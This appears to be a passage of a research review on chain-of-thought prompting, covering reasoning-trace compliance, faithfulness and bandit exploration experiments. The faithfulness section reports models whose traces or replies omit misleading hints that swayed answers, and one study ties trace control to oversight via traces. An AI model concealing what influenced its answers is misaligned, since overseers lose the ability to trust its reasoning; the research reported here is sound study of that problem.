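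Where a paper had tried several prompts of either type, Sprague and colleagues used the best one. The averages therefore reflect some prompt tuning, and a fixed sentence such as "think step by step" may do worse. Some of the larger gains outside the three leading categories came from tasks with hidden arithmetic or logic. One spatial reasoning test, for example, can be solved by counting the paces taken in each direction.

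Sprague and colleagues then tested models on 20 datasets, comparing a prompt that asked for steps with one that told the model to answer immediately. They report using 14 models, but their list names 12, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. As in the earlier results, the benefit depended on the task. Asking for steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems, but by close to zero on tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Worked examples did little to change which tasks benefited from the steps.

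Sprague and colleagues also tested whether the gains were significant on 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning. With 14 models, this gave 182 combinations, some of which would look significant by chance, so they set a strict threshold. Fifty-nine combinations passed it. Of these, 26 came from MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which are collections of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Ten of the models also improved significantly on StrategyQA, which was designed to require several steps, though text-davinci-002 had shown no clear gain on it.

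To see where the MMLU gains came from, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. On the remaining questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with steps, and no feature of the non-mathematical questions predicted when steps would help.

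The criterion is more useful for explaining a result afterward than for deciding in advance whether to ask for steps, because an equals sign that appears only in the response can't be seen until the model has written them. It suggests that writing steps helps the model carry out a calculation, and a further experiment tested this on mathematics and logic problems. The model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. It then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or left the plan for software to run. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain in many cases. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it in software beat both other methods in most settings.

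This suggests that, for an agent that can run code, "write a program and run it" would often be a more useful instruction than "think step by step". But Sprague and colleagues didn't test agents, and they left out long-horizon planning, where early choices affect later options. Their direct prompt also told the model to answer immediately, so the gains probably overstate what the phrase adds to a prompt that doesn't say whether to reason first.

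### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where written steps would harm models by testing them on six psychology tasks in which deliberation lowers human performance. Models did significantly worse with steps on three of them, which involved implicit statistical learning, visual recognition, and classification where the pattern has exceptions.

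Implicit statistical learning means picking up a regularity without being able to state it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a person sees strings of letters that follow an artificial grammar and then judges whether new strings fit it. People who go by feel tend to be more accurate than those who look for explicit rules. A model that writes out steps has to state a rule, and if the rule is too crude, the model may get a wrong answer where it would have been right without the steps. This would also explain the trouble with exceptions, since a rule that fits most of the items is easy to state but gives wrong answers for the rest.

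Human difficulty is only a rough guide, though, because accuracy clearly dropped in only half of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues also found that written steps maintained or improved accuracy in tasks where verbal thinking helps people.

People writing instructions for an agent can easily miss the harm. An agent that screens invoices might add up line items and judge whether an invoice looks unusual in the same run. A standing instruction to reason step by step would probably help with the addition and could hurt the judgment, but the agent's overall accuracy might still go up.

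### When the model already writes steps

By 2024, many instruction-tuned models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems without being asked. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested what the phrase still adds for three such models on GSM8K. One condition gave only the problem. The other added "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

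| Model | Problem only | With the phrase | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 14.1 | 43 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 2.3 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 2.3 | 20 |

One problem shows why Llama had more to gain. The task is to work out how much water is left after someone mixes two fruit drinks and spills a litre. Llama opened its reply with "16 liters", then calculated the right answer, 15, but continued through more confused steps and returned to 16. Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics, worked through the problem first and answered 15. Putting the phrase at the start of the reply prevents a model from opening with an answer, as Llama did.

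The gains for Mathstral and Qwen are small enough to need caution. With about 1,300 problems, a simple 95% confidence interval for either gain runs from about zero to nearly five points, though comparing the results question by question would narrow it. The same gain could also result from the phrase correcting 5% of the answers and spoiling 2.7%.

The size of the effect for Llama also depends on the comparison prompt. On GSM8K, He and colleagues found a 55-point difference between prompts with the phrase and prompts instructing the model not to explain itself. Pushkin and colleagues found a 14-point difference for the same model when the comparison prompt had no such instruction. Accuracy with the phrase was nearly equal in the two studies, at 79.3% and 81.4%, so almost all of the disagreement comes from the baseline. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether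 to add the phrase to a prompt that doesn't forbid reasoning.

Few-shot examples from GSM8K's own training set, long a standard way of testing new models, did worse than "think step by step". Across the settings that Pushkin and colleagues tried, Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with the examples and Qwen at most 87.6%, both below their accuracy on the bare problem. Llama reached about 80% with the examples, well above its 67.3% on the bare problem but slightly below its result with the phrase.

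Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model towards writing steps, which helps if it would otherwise answer at once. But they also push it to copy their style and format, and may bring in irrelevant context. If the model already writes good steps without them, the examples only distract it. The phrase "think step by step" gives lighter guidance and imposes almost no format, so it should do less harm.

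A further test supports the part about style. When the examples were solutions that each model had written itself, Mathstral scored between 81.6% and 83.6% and Qwen about 89.5%, close to their results on the bare problem. However, the terseness of GSM8K's solutions may be a simpler explanation than distraction, because a model that copies them will write out less of the calculation. Model-written examples would remove both the distraction and the terseness.

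The formatting results measure compliance separately from accuracy. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the final number, and one scoring method looked for exactly that. After a single example, Qwen left out the required ending in 96.5% of its answers and scored 3.0%. When the researchers instead asked the model to extract the final number from the same solutions, the score was 86.9%. An explicit instruction about the format cut the invalid answers to 0.7%, but accuracy under this second scoring method fell to 83.4%. The same instruction slightly raised accuracy in Llama and Mathstral, so the drop isn't general.

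Pushkin and colleagues expect free-form answers to eventually beat human-written prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Their data don't show this yet, since all three models still gained from the phrase. They also tested only small models from 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters, on a single test of school arithmetic.

### Reasoning models

Pushkin and colleagues call Mathstral and Qwen "reasoning-specialized", but neither writes the long, separate reasoning trace that true reasoning models do. The available experiments on true reasoning models mostly vary the amount of reasoning through a setting or a limit, without changing the wording of the prompt.

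More reasoning doesn't help models uniformly. *BrainBench* (2026) tested commonsense questions with an extended thinking mode. The mode helped on questions where a literal reading misses someone's social intent. It hurt on some trick questions, including ones about everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and changed it to a wrong one after further reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning correlated with failure on questions about what other people believe or want. Capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that length caused some of them. The correlation alone would prove little, since hard questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers.

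The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general pattern as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. It also cites work on agents that kept elaborating their plans without carrying them out. Telling such an agent to think more would not help, and in an experiment described later, a 70-billion-parameter model did worse when its prompt told it to think.

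None of these experiments tested a frontier reasoning model on the same prompt with and without "think step by step". The closest result comes from He and colleagues, who found a gain in one reasoning model on graduate-level science questions, but their comparison prompt asked for an answer without explanation. These experiments therefore don't show how the phrase affects the strongest models of 2026. If those models write steps in nearly every run, the effect on mathematics should be small, but that is a prediction from the behaviour of older models.

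Comparing two prompts would not be enough to test the prediction. According to the survey, some reasoning models keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, and some discard a correct answer supplied in the prompt and work the problem out again. With such a model, an experimenter who relied on the instruction to prevent reasoning steps could get them in both conditions. A small difference in accuracy could then mean either that the steps were useless or that the model wrote them both times, and the experimenter would have to check the reasoning traces to find out which.

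## Experiments on whether models reason as they are told

A reasoning model usually writes steps even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, so an instruction about reasoning can mainly change how it reasons. A user might ask it to compare two approaches, keep its reasoning short or check a draft before replying. Such a request improves a decision only if the model follows it and the decision depends on the reasoning it writes.

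### Rules for the reasoning trace

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired each of 300 questions with one rule about how to write the reasoning trace. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The six types of rule were all simple enough for a program to check. The researchers tested six open-weight models, because the closed models of the time did not return the necessary traces. Every prompt also included "Think step-by-step", so the experiment measures compliance with the added rule, not the effect of that phrase.

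In a second condition, each model had to write out its reasoning in the reply and apply the same rule there. Compliance averaged 57.3% in the reply but only 15.6% in the trace, so the models could evidently follow many of the rules they broke in the trace. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest compliance in the trace, reached 25.0% there and 78.7% in the reply.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, later ran the benchmark on another model, Qwen3-32B. It complied in 13% of traces overall, with large differences between the rules:

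| Rule for the trace | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Use only a given language | 44 |
| Use no commas | 26 |
| End with a given disclaimer | 7 |
| Stay under a word limit | 0 |
| Wrap the reasoning in JSON, a data format | 0 |
| Write in capital letters | 0 |

The original six models showed a similar spread. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model followed the rules about JSON or capitals in its reasoning trace, though GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON rule in its reply 75% of the time.

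A model can also comply with some rules by accident. To account for this, Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at a length that only 20% of a model's traces stayed below when it had no limit. A model that ignored the rule would therefore score about 20%, and only a higher score would show an effect. The paper's main text describes a separate limit for each model, but according to its appendix, all six models received limits based on GPT-OSS-120B. That model usually writes the shortest traces, so the others could score well below 20% while ignoring the rule, which may be why Qwen3-32B scored zero.

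Fourteen of the 52 instructions for the language rule asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. All six models scored above this baseline, but a score only slightly above it would be no evidence that the instruction worked.

Compliance was also lower on harder questions. Kwon and colleagues found a positive correlation between compliance and accuracy across the five question sets for all six models, with an average of 0.78. Harder questions lead to longer traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule. The correlations remained positive after an adjustment for length, although DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Each correlation is based on only five data points, so the agreement between models is better evidence than any single correlation.

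Changing the prompt did little to raise compliance. In three models, naming the exact markers around the reasoning trace made no significant difference. Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but only failures got a second attempt, so the rate couldn't fall. Even with the retry, every model stayed below 45%.

Kwon and colleagues also finetuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of its own traces, which they had rewritten to obey the rules. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, a drop that could be due to chance with 300 questions. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy was down to 68%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

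### Failure at the first word

An instruction can influence a model and still fail nearly every time. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning trace with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89% when the prompt contains no rule about the trace, and 99.40% when it contains one, such as writing in capitals. For four such rules, nearly all of the failed traces broke the rule at the first word.

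The researchers then compared the probabilities of permitted first words with and without the instruction. In both models they examined, the instruction raised these probabilities for every rule, but the permitted words' combined probability still averaged below 0.25%. Compliance rose substantially when the researchers intervened directly on the opening words, so part of the difficulty lay in starting the trace correctly.

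Reasoning models can score higher than this. GLM-5.2's compliance score averaged 50.0% across eight rules, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3-32B. GLM-5.2's opening words also varied more. Van Deventer and colleagues study this kind of control because people use reasoning traces to oversee models, and the traces might be less informative if models could freely control them.

An instruction that requires an unusual opening has to overcome a strong habit from training. "Think step by step" avoids this problem in a reasoning model, because the model's usual opening already leads to steps.

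### Reasoning skill and obedience

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to reason better tends to make it worse at following instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF, contains 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints on the response, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a closing phrase. A response passes if it satisfies every constraint, even if its answer is wrong. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, passed on 50.7%.

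Their clearest evidence for a trade-off is that three reasoning models scored between 12 and 23 points lower on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, than the instruction-tuned models they were trained from. However, all three had learned by imitating worked solutions, and further training on a narrow set of examples might weaken instruction following even if the examples contained no long reasoning.

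Fu and colleagues also trained four models. Training Qwen2.5-7B by imitation and then reinforcement learning raised its average accuracy on mathematics tests from 13.6% to 32.8% but lowered its compliance from 16.0% to 7.6%. Compliance fell by at most 2.1 percentage points in the other three models under the same training, which is within the range of chance for 420 problems.

Longer reasoning also seems to reduce compliance. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model with a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, it passed 19.1% of the MathIF problems and averaged 28.7% on the mathematics tests. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it passed 14.3% and averaged 39.8%. They suggest that a long trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they tested this by repeating the constraints at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy fell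 from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Across the 23 models, however, those that solved problems more accurately also tended to follow instructions better. The five most accurate models on problems without constraints all passed on at least 40% of the constrained ones, while the four least accurate all passed on fewer than 28%. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) also cites earlier work in which training models to write thoughts before answering improved their general instruction following. Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to obey rules about its reasoning trace, which raised compliance on ReasonIF from 13% to 97% and hardly changed accuracy on olympiad-level problems, at 59% compared with 61%. Reduced obedience therefore looks like a common side effect of reasoning training, but not an unavoidable consequence of reasoning well.

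### From odd formats to useful instructions

A model that ignores an instruction to reason in capital letters might still follow a more useful one. Yakovleva and colleagues tested three practical instructions on the untrained Qwen3-32B. The model complied in 1% of traces when told to include a draft answer, in 2% when told to work through four sections, one of them a verification, and in 4% when told to compare two approaches and choose one.

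These rates show that the problem extends beyond odd formats, but they probably understate how often the model did something useful, because each instruction required exact labels or tags. A trace that compared two approaches in ordinary prose would count as a failure, even though it would satisfy most people who asked for a comparison.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested plainer requests, including "Think step by step". They used six models whose built-in reasoning can be turned off or, in one model, reduced to a minimum. A language model judged whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference, and agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time.

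With the setting off, adding "Think step by step" often brought visible reasoning back towards the level seen with the setting on. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which mostly still answered yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions without showing steps, so the phrase does not always produce even visible reasoning.

The opposite instruction was "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The shares of responses with visible reasoning, in per cent, were:

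| Type of question | Built-in reasoning off | Off, with the instruction not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 |

On the open-ended questions, the instruction removed visible reasoning from 38% of responses, a large effect, but the models still did not follow it in most cases. In the five models whose reasoning the setting could turn off completely, average accuracy fell by about 15 points on these questions but barely changed on yes-or-no questions.

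Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice problems in other forms to test whether the form affected how often Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly with its built-in reasoning off. The model did so on 87% of the originals and 90% of the open-ended versions, but on only 37% of the versions that proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. An agent that picks its next action from a short list might likewise skip steps more often than one that has to compose a plan, though this experiment did not include agents.

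### Whether the answer depends on the steps

The loss of accuracy on open-ended questions suggests that writing steps helps models reach the right answer, but it doesn't show that a model based a particular answer on the steps it wrote. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong, since a model may rely on a mistaken step.

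*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes two lines of research on faithfulness that date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that a model can write a justification for an answer that actually came from a bias. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning trace by cutting it short, introducing errors or paraphrasing it.

The cafeteria problem from the first chain-of-thought experiments shows how such an intervention works. The model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. If an experimenter changes the first result to 5 and lets the model continue, a model that relies on the step should answer 11. If it still answers 9, it may have ignored the step, or noticed the error and corrected it. Garcia pointed out in 2026 that the position of the answer can also distort the result. If the altered trace already ends with an answer, the model may copy it without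 using the steps before it.

The other approach changes something outside the trace and checks whether the trace mentions it. A typical experiment adds a misleading hint to a question and selects the cases where the hint influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues applied this approach to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Van Deventer and colleagues, Chen's and Turpin's work shows that models can leave out information that influenced an answer, even without an explicit incentive to conceal it.

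*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of these cases, only in its reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining third, it acknowledged the hint in both. Someone who read only the replies would have missed the influence in about two thirds of the cases. Reading the traces as well would have revealed it in most of those, but a trace that doesn't mention a hint doesn't prove that the hint had no effect.

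Models can also write steps that they would call illogical on review. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers that rested on plainly illogical steps. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own answers in a separate session, it found an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. But it also flagged 40 questions without a confirmed error, so its reviews were imprecise.

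### Content or length

Written steps might help because of what they contain, or simply because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. Wang and Reid tried to separate the two explanations. They sampled many answers to the same question from each of 25 models, then paired short answers with longer ones that a language model classified as following the same plan. The longer answer in each pair had at least 1.5 times as many tokens.

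Matching the plans almost removed the association between long answers and wrong ones that hard problems create. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the differences in accuracy were:

| Group of models | Longer minus shorter answers (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.3 |

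Length made a larger difference on the easier GSM8K problems for some models without reasoning training. Mistral-7B, for example, gained 7.9 points.

Wang and Reid also had a language model label what the longer answers added, without seeing which answers were correct. Restating or elaborating a point was no more common when the longer answer won than when it lost. Checking was more common when it won, in both the DeepSeek models and the other reasoning models. This correlation doesn't prove that the checks produced the correct answers.

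A second experiment gave models rewritten traces, with the same steps in a short or a long version and the numbers masked to prevent copying. The long version typically scored one to four points higher. Wang and Reid report a gain in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark under at least one of two methods for verifying that the steps matched. This criterion is lenient, because between 16 and 21 combinations would meet it by chance if length had no effect. Only one of the methods worked for 12 combinations, but the other 20 had two chances to pass.

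In a more informative test, they padded a short trace to the length of a detailed one with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning. In six models, accuracy with the padded trace stayed within five points of accuracy with the short one. A detailed trace of similar length raised accuracy by 2 to 25 points over the padded one. The 2022 experiment that replaced the steps with rows of dots gave similar results. Extra passes through the model may still help, but in these tests extra length without useful content gave little or no benefit.

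These results suggest asking for a particular check rather than for longer reasoning. But a model can go through the steps of a check without finding the error. Yakovleva and colleagues wanted Qwen3-32B to draft a response, review it against the user's constraints and revise it if necessary. The untrained model never completed this procedure when asked, but after training it did so in 92% of responses. On single constraints of the types used in training, accuracy rose from 85% without the procedure to 96% with it, though training alone accounted for four of those 11 percentage points. There was no clear gain on unfamiliar types of constraint.

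Despite the high compliance rate, the procedure repaired only about 11% of the faulty drafts, mainly because the trained model failed to detect errors. Of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, the model flagged and revised 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded.

### Testing the decision

When a model writes out steps after being told to "think step by step", its text has changed, but whether its decision has changed needs a separate test. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a weakness that reasoning did not change. Four models evaluated sources with either valid or impossible statistics, and their scores for the two kinds of source differed by at most 0.03, whether built-in reasoning was on or off.

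An experimenter can test whether an agent depends on its written steps by editing them. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a comparison in which supplier B is cheapest and then orders from B. In a copy of the run, the experimenter edits the comparison so that supplier C is cheapest, changes any prices elsewhere in the prompt to match, and lets the agent continue. If the agent still orders from B, the comparison probably had little influence on the order. If it switches to C, the order depends on the prices in the prompt, but the agent could be reading them from the supplier's message instead of its own comparison. Changing only the comparison would separate these two sources, though an agent that noticed the mismatch might check the original prices.

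## Experiments on a single agent's strategy

A single choice can't reveal an agent's strategy, so an experimenter has to observe many choices and judge them against a standard. Games and simple decision problems provide such a standard because researchers already know good strategies for them.

### Bandits and regret

The instruction "explore before you commit" has an exact counterpart in the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees a result only for the arm it chose. It can explore by trying an arm it knows little about, or exploit by choosing the arm with the best record so far.

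Regret measures what the agent loses by not choosing the best arm every time. If μ* is the best arm's probability of paying out and μ(aₜ) is that of the arm chosen in round t, then over T rounds

regret = (μ* − μ(a₁)) + (μ* − μ(a₂)) + … + (μ* − μ(a_T))

Suppose the purchasing agent places 100 orders with two suppliers. Supplier A delivers on time 80% of the time and supplier B 60%, so each order with B adds 0.2 to the regret. The agent tries each supplier once, and A is late while B is on time, which has a 12% chance of happening. A greedy agent, which always picks the supplier with the best average so far, will never return to A, because A's average is zero and B's will always be higher. It places 99 orders with B, for a regret of 19.8, or about 20 extra late deliveries. An agent that alternates between the suppliers has a regret of 10. One that tries each supplier ten times and then stays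 with the one with the better record has a regret of 2 if it settles on A, but it will settle on B about one time in six.

With better rules, the agent keeps exploring, but less and less. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often. In one common version, the bonus after n tries is 1/√n. After its one late delivery, A scores 0 + 1 = 1. Once B has delivered six of ten orders on time, it scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92, so the agent goes back to A. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a plausible payoff probability for each arm based on its record and picks the arm with the highest draw. This can also lead the agent to retry neglected arms.

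### Getting GPT-4 to explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 explore without extra training. In the main task, the model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The prompt described the problem and gave the history of earlier rounds.

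The experiment used 32 prompt designs, built from five two-way choices. The prompt described either buttons or advertisements, and it either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or stayed neutral. It gave the history as a raw list or as a summary of the number of tries and average payoff for each arm. It asked for one arm or for a probability for each, and it either allowed the model to write out its steps or asked for the answer alone.

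Total payoff over 100 rounds was too noisy a measure. GPT-4's median payoff with the most basic prompt was higher than UCB's, even though GPT-4 had abandoned the best button in half of its runs. The researchers therefore counted the runs in which the agent never chose the best button in the second half. They also measured how evenly it spread its choices, on a scale from 0 (it never chose at least one of the buttons) to 1 (it chose all five equally often). A high value late in a run means the agent isn't using what it has learned.

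GPT-4 did better than the other two models. Its results at temperature 0, with ten runs per prompt, were:

| Prompt or rule | Runs that abandoned the best button (%) | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 50 | 0.03 |
| Basic, with hint to explore | 70 | 0.05 |
| Basic, with summarised history | 60 | 0.07 |
| Basic, with request for steps | 50 | 0.09 |
| Hint, summary and request for steps | 30 | 0.09 |
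| The same, with the request repeated at the end | 0 | 0.33 |
| Greedy rule | 48 | 0.05 |
| UCB | 2 | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0.28 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button about as often as the greedy rule, which doesn't explore at all. The hint to explore didn't help on its own, and the apparent increase from 50% to 70% reflects a difference of only two runs. When the prompt asked for probabilities and software used them to draw a button, GPT-4 no longer abandoned the best one, but it spread its choices too evenly, scoring 0.41 with the basic prompt and 0.49 with the hint, summary and steps added.

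The one prompt that succeeded combined the hint, the summary and a repeated request for steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the request because GPT-4 often didn't write steps when only the system prompt asked for them. With the summary, the model no longer had to work out five averages from a list of up to 100 results. Writing steps would help it weigh those averages against the number of tries, but only if it had the right averages.

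Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%, so the researchers ran a longer test with 200 rounds and 40 runs per prompt. GPT-4 abandoned the best button in one run (3%) with the successful prompt, which summarized the history, and in five runs (12%) when the same prompt contained the raw history. That difference could be due to chance, although five failures are clearly more than expected at UCB's 2% failure rate. The successful prompt made a disastrous run less likely by making GPT-4 explore more, but the extra exploration lowered the payoff in a typical run. The median payoff was 0.54 with the summary and 0.65 with the raw history, on a scale where always choosing the best button would average 1.

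The hint's own effect is also unknown, because GPT-4 never received the summary and the repeated request without the hint. A separate study by Park and colleagues, described by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, provides some independent evidence that preparing the history matters. GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on the same five-button task when Park and colleagues asked for steps and probabilities and presented past results in a mathematically reweighted form. Both models failed without the reweighting.

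### Telling models outright to explore

In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found that a simple change of wording did help. They tested two prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, using three- and five-armed bandits with randomly drawn payoff probabilities. They told the model to maximise its reward either by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success (the implicit prompt) or by "finding out which arm" had that probability (the explicit prompt).

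With the implicit prompt, the models often settled on a poor arm early. The explicit prompt lowered regret, and GPT-4 with this prompt had the lowest regret of the four models. On two-armed bandits, it was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the payoff probabilities differed by at least 0.4, but it performed poorly when they differed by 0.2.

This last result reduces the apparent conflict with the earlier study, whose main task had the same gap of 0.2 and more arms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that most GPT-4 prompts did well on an easier task with four arms and a gap of 0.5. The two studies also used different measures of success. With randomly drawn probabilities, the second-best arm may be almost as good as the best. An agent that settles on it then has little regret, but the same run would count as a complete failure by the earlier study's measure.

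The comparison prompts also differ. In their implicit wording, Sasso and colleagues tell the agent to pull the best arm as if it already knew which one that was. This may lead it to commit early, so part of the improvement could come from removing a misleading sentence. In preliminary tests, encouraging "an efficient exploration approach" or stating the number of rounds did not improve results.

Sasso and colleagues also tested exploration on a five-by-five grid with a reward on a random, hidden square. One version of the prompt asked only for the next move. A second asked for a plan first, and a third asked the model to use its record of visited squares in the plan. The scores over 100 episodes, in per cent, were:

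| Model | Move only | Plan first | Plan using the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 68 | 27 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 49 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 70 | 84 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 68 | 86 | 86 |

Asking for a plan raised GPT-4's score by 14 points and Gemini 1.5's by 18 but lowered Gemini 1.0's by 41, so a test on GPT-4 alone would have suggested that it helps. The software also added each plan to the record in later prompts, so a bad plan could have kept misleading the model, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of planning itself. The more specific request to use the record worked no better than the simple one for GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5, and models given it still kept returning to squares they had already searched.

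### Exploring and exploiting apart

An agent can do badly on a bandit problem because it doesn't try enough arms, or because it can't tell which arm has done best. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately, and a later revision added GPT-5 models.

In the exploitation test, the model received a raw history of results for five arms and only had to name the one with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the history was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-4's errors help explain why a hint to explore did so little for it in 2024, since an agent that tries every arm but misreads the results will still end up on the wrong one.

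In a harder version, the best action depended on two numbers that changed from round to round. The history of 4,000 rounds was too long for the prompt, so software shortened it by either selecting the most similar past cases or averaging groups of them. GPT-4 then chose the better of two actions about 80% to 90% of the time without written steps and about 60% to 85% with them. Asking for steps can therefore make an agent's choices worse even in a numerical task. A simple linear regression did better than the models in these tests. Letting GPT-4 run Python code improved its results on a smaller version of the task, but that experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours. Without code, it cost a few dollars and took under five minutes.

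The exploration test gave models a very large set of options and asked them to suggest a few worth trying. A standard bandit algorithm then chose among the suggestions for 1,000 rounds. On a film recommendation task, the algorithm earned a reward of 735 with ten suggestions from the small model Mistral-7B, compared with 570 with ten random films.

The models managed this without special encouragement. When Harris and Slivkins added a request for variety to prompts for scientific paper titles or answers to philosophical questions, the rewards hardly changed. Telling the models to ignore a film's popularity made no significant difference to the reward either. The models may still have followed these instructions, because a different set of suggestions can earn the same reward.

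The bandit studies suggest that an instruction to explore helps when the agent would otherwise commit too early and can already interpret its results. The instruction can't make up for misread data, so preparing the history for the agent may help more. A harness can do this with records kept outside the model. GPT-5-mini's perfect exploitation score shows that it could interpret the results in that test, but exploration and exploitation were tested separately, and an agent that recognises the best average may still fail to try every arm.

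### Personas on the Ludo board

A persona instruction tells a model what character or style to adopt, such as a cautious or aggressive player. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested such instructions in Ludo, a race game in which each player rolls a die to move four pieces around a board. Landing on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to the start, except on safe squares. A piece finishes by landing exactly on its final square.

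The benchmark has 480 board positions, 40 in each of 12 categories. Most categories offer a particular choice, such as capturing a piece or moving to a safe square. The six models were Qwen-Plus, Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-Chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. Each played every position once with no persona and once with each of four personas (aggressive, greedy, safe and unforgiving). Jain and Kumar judged the models' moves against those of a program that searches two moves ahead and averages over the possible dice rolls. Without a persona, the models chose the same move as this program only 40% to 46% of the time.

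Jain and Kumar scored how well each model's behaviour matched each persona, with 1.0 as a perfect match. Most scores were between 0.3 and 0.5. The two strong exceptions were Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 0.93 with the aggressive persona, and Qwen-Plus, which scored 0.83 with the greedy one. Jain and Kumar conclude that personas do not reliably control a model's decisions.

Their most striking example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which captured more often when told to play safely. In positions that offered a capture or a safe square, its capture rate rose from 66% to 88%. The full results for these positions, in per cent of valid moves, put the example in a different light:

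| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Greedy | Safe | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 42 | 15 | 53 | 40 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 71 | 80 | 63 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10 | 20 | 23 | 15 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66 | 84 | 75 | 88 | 72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29 | 19 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 17 |

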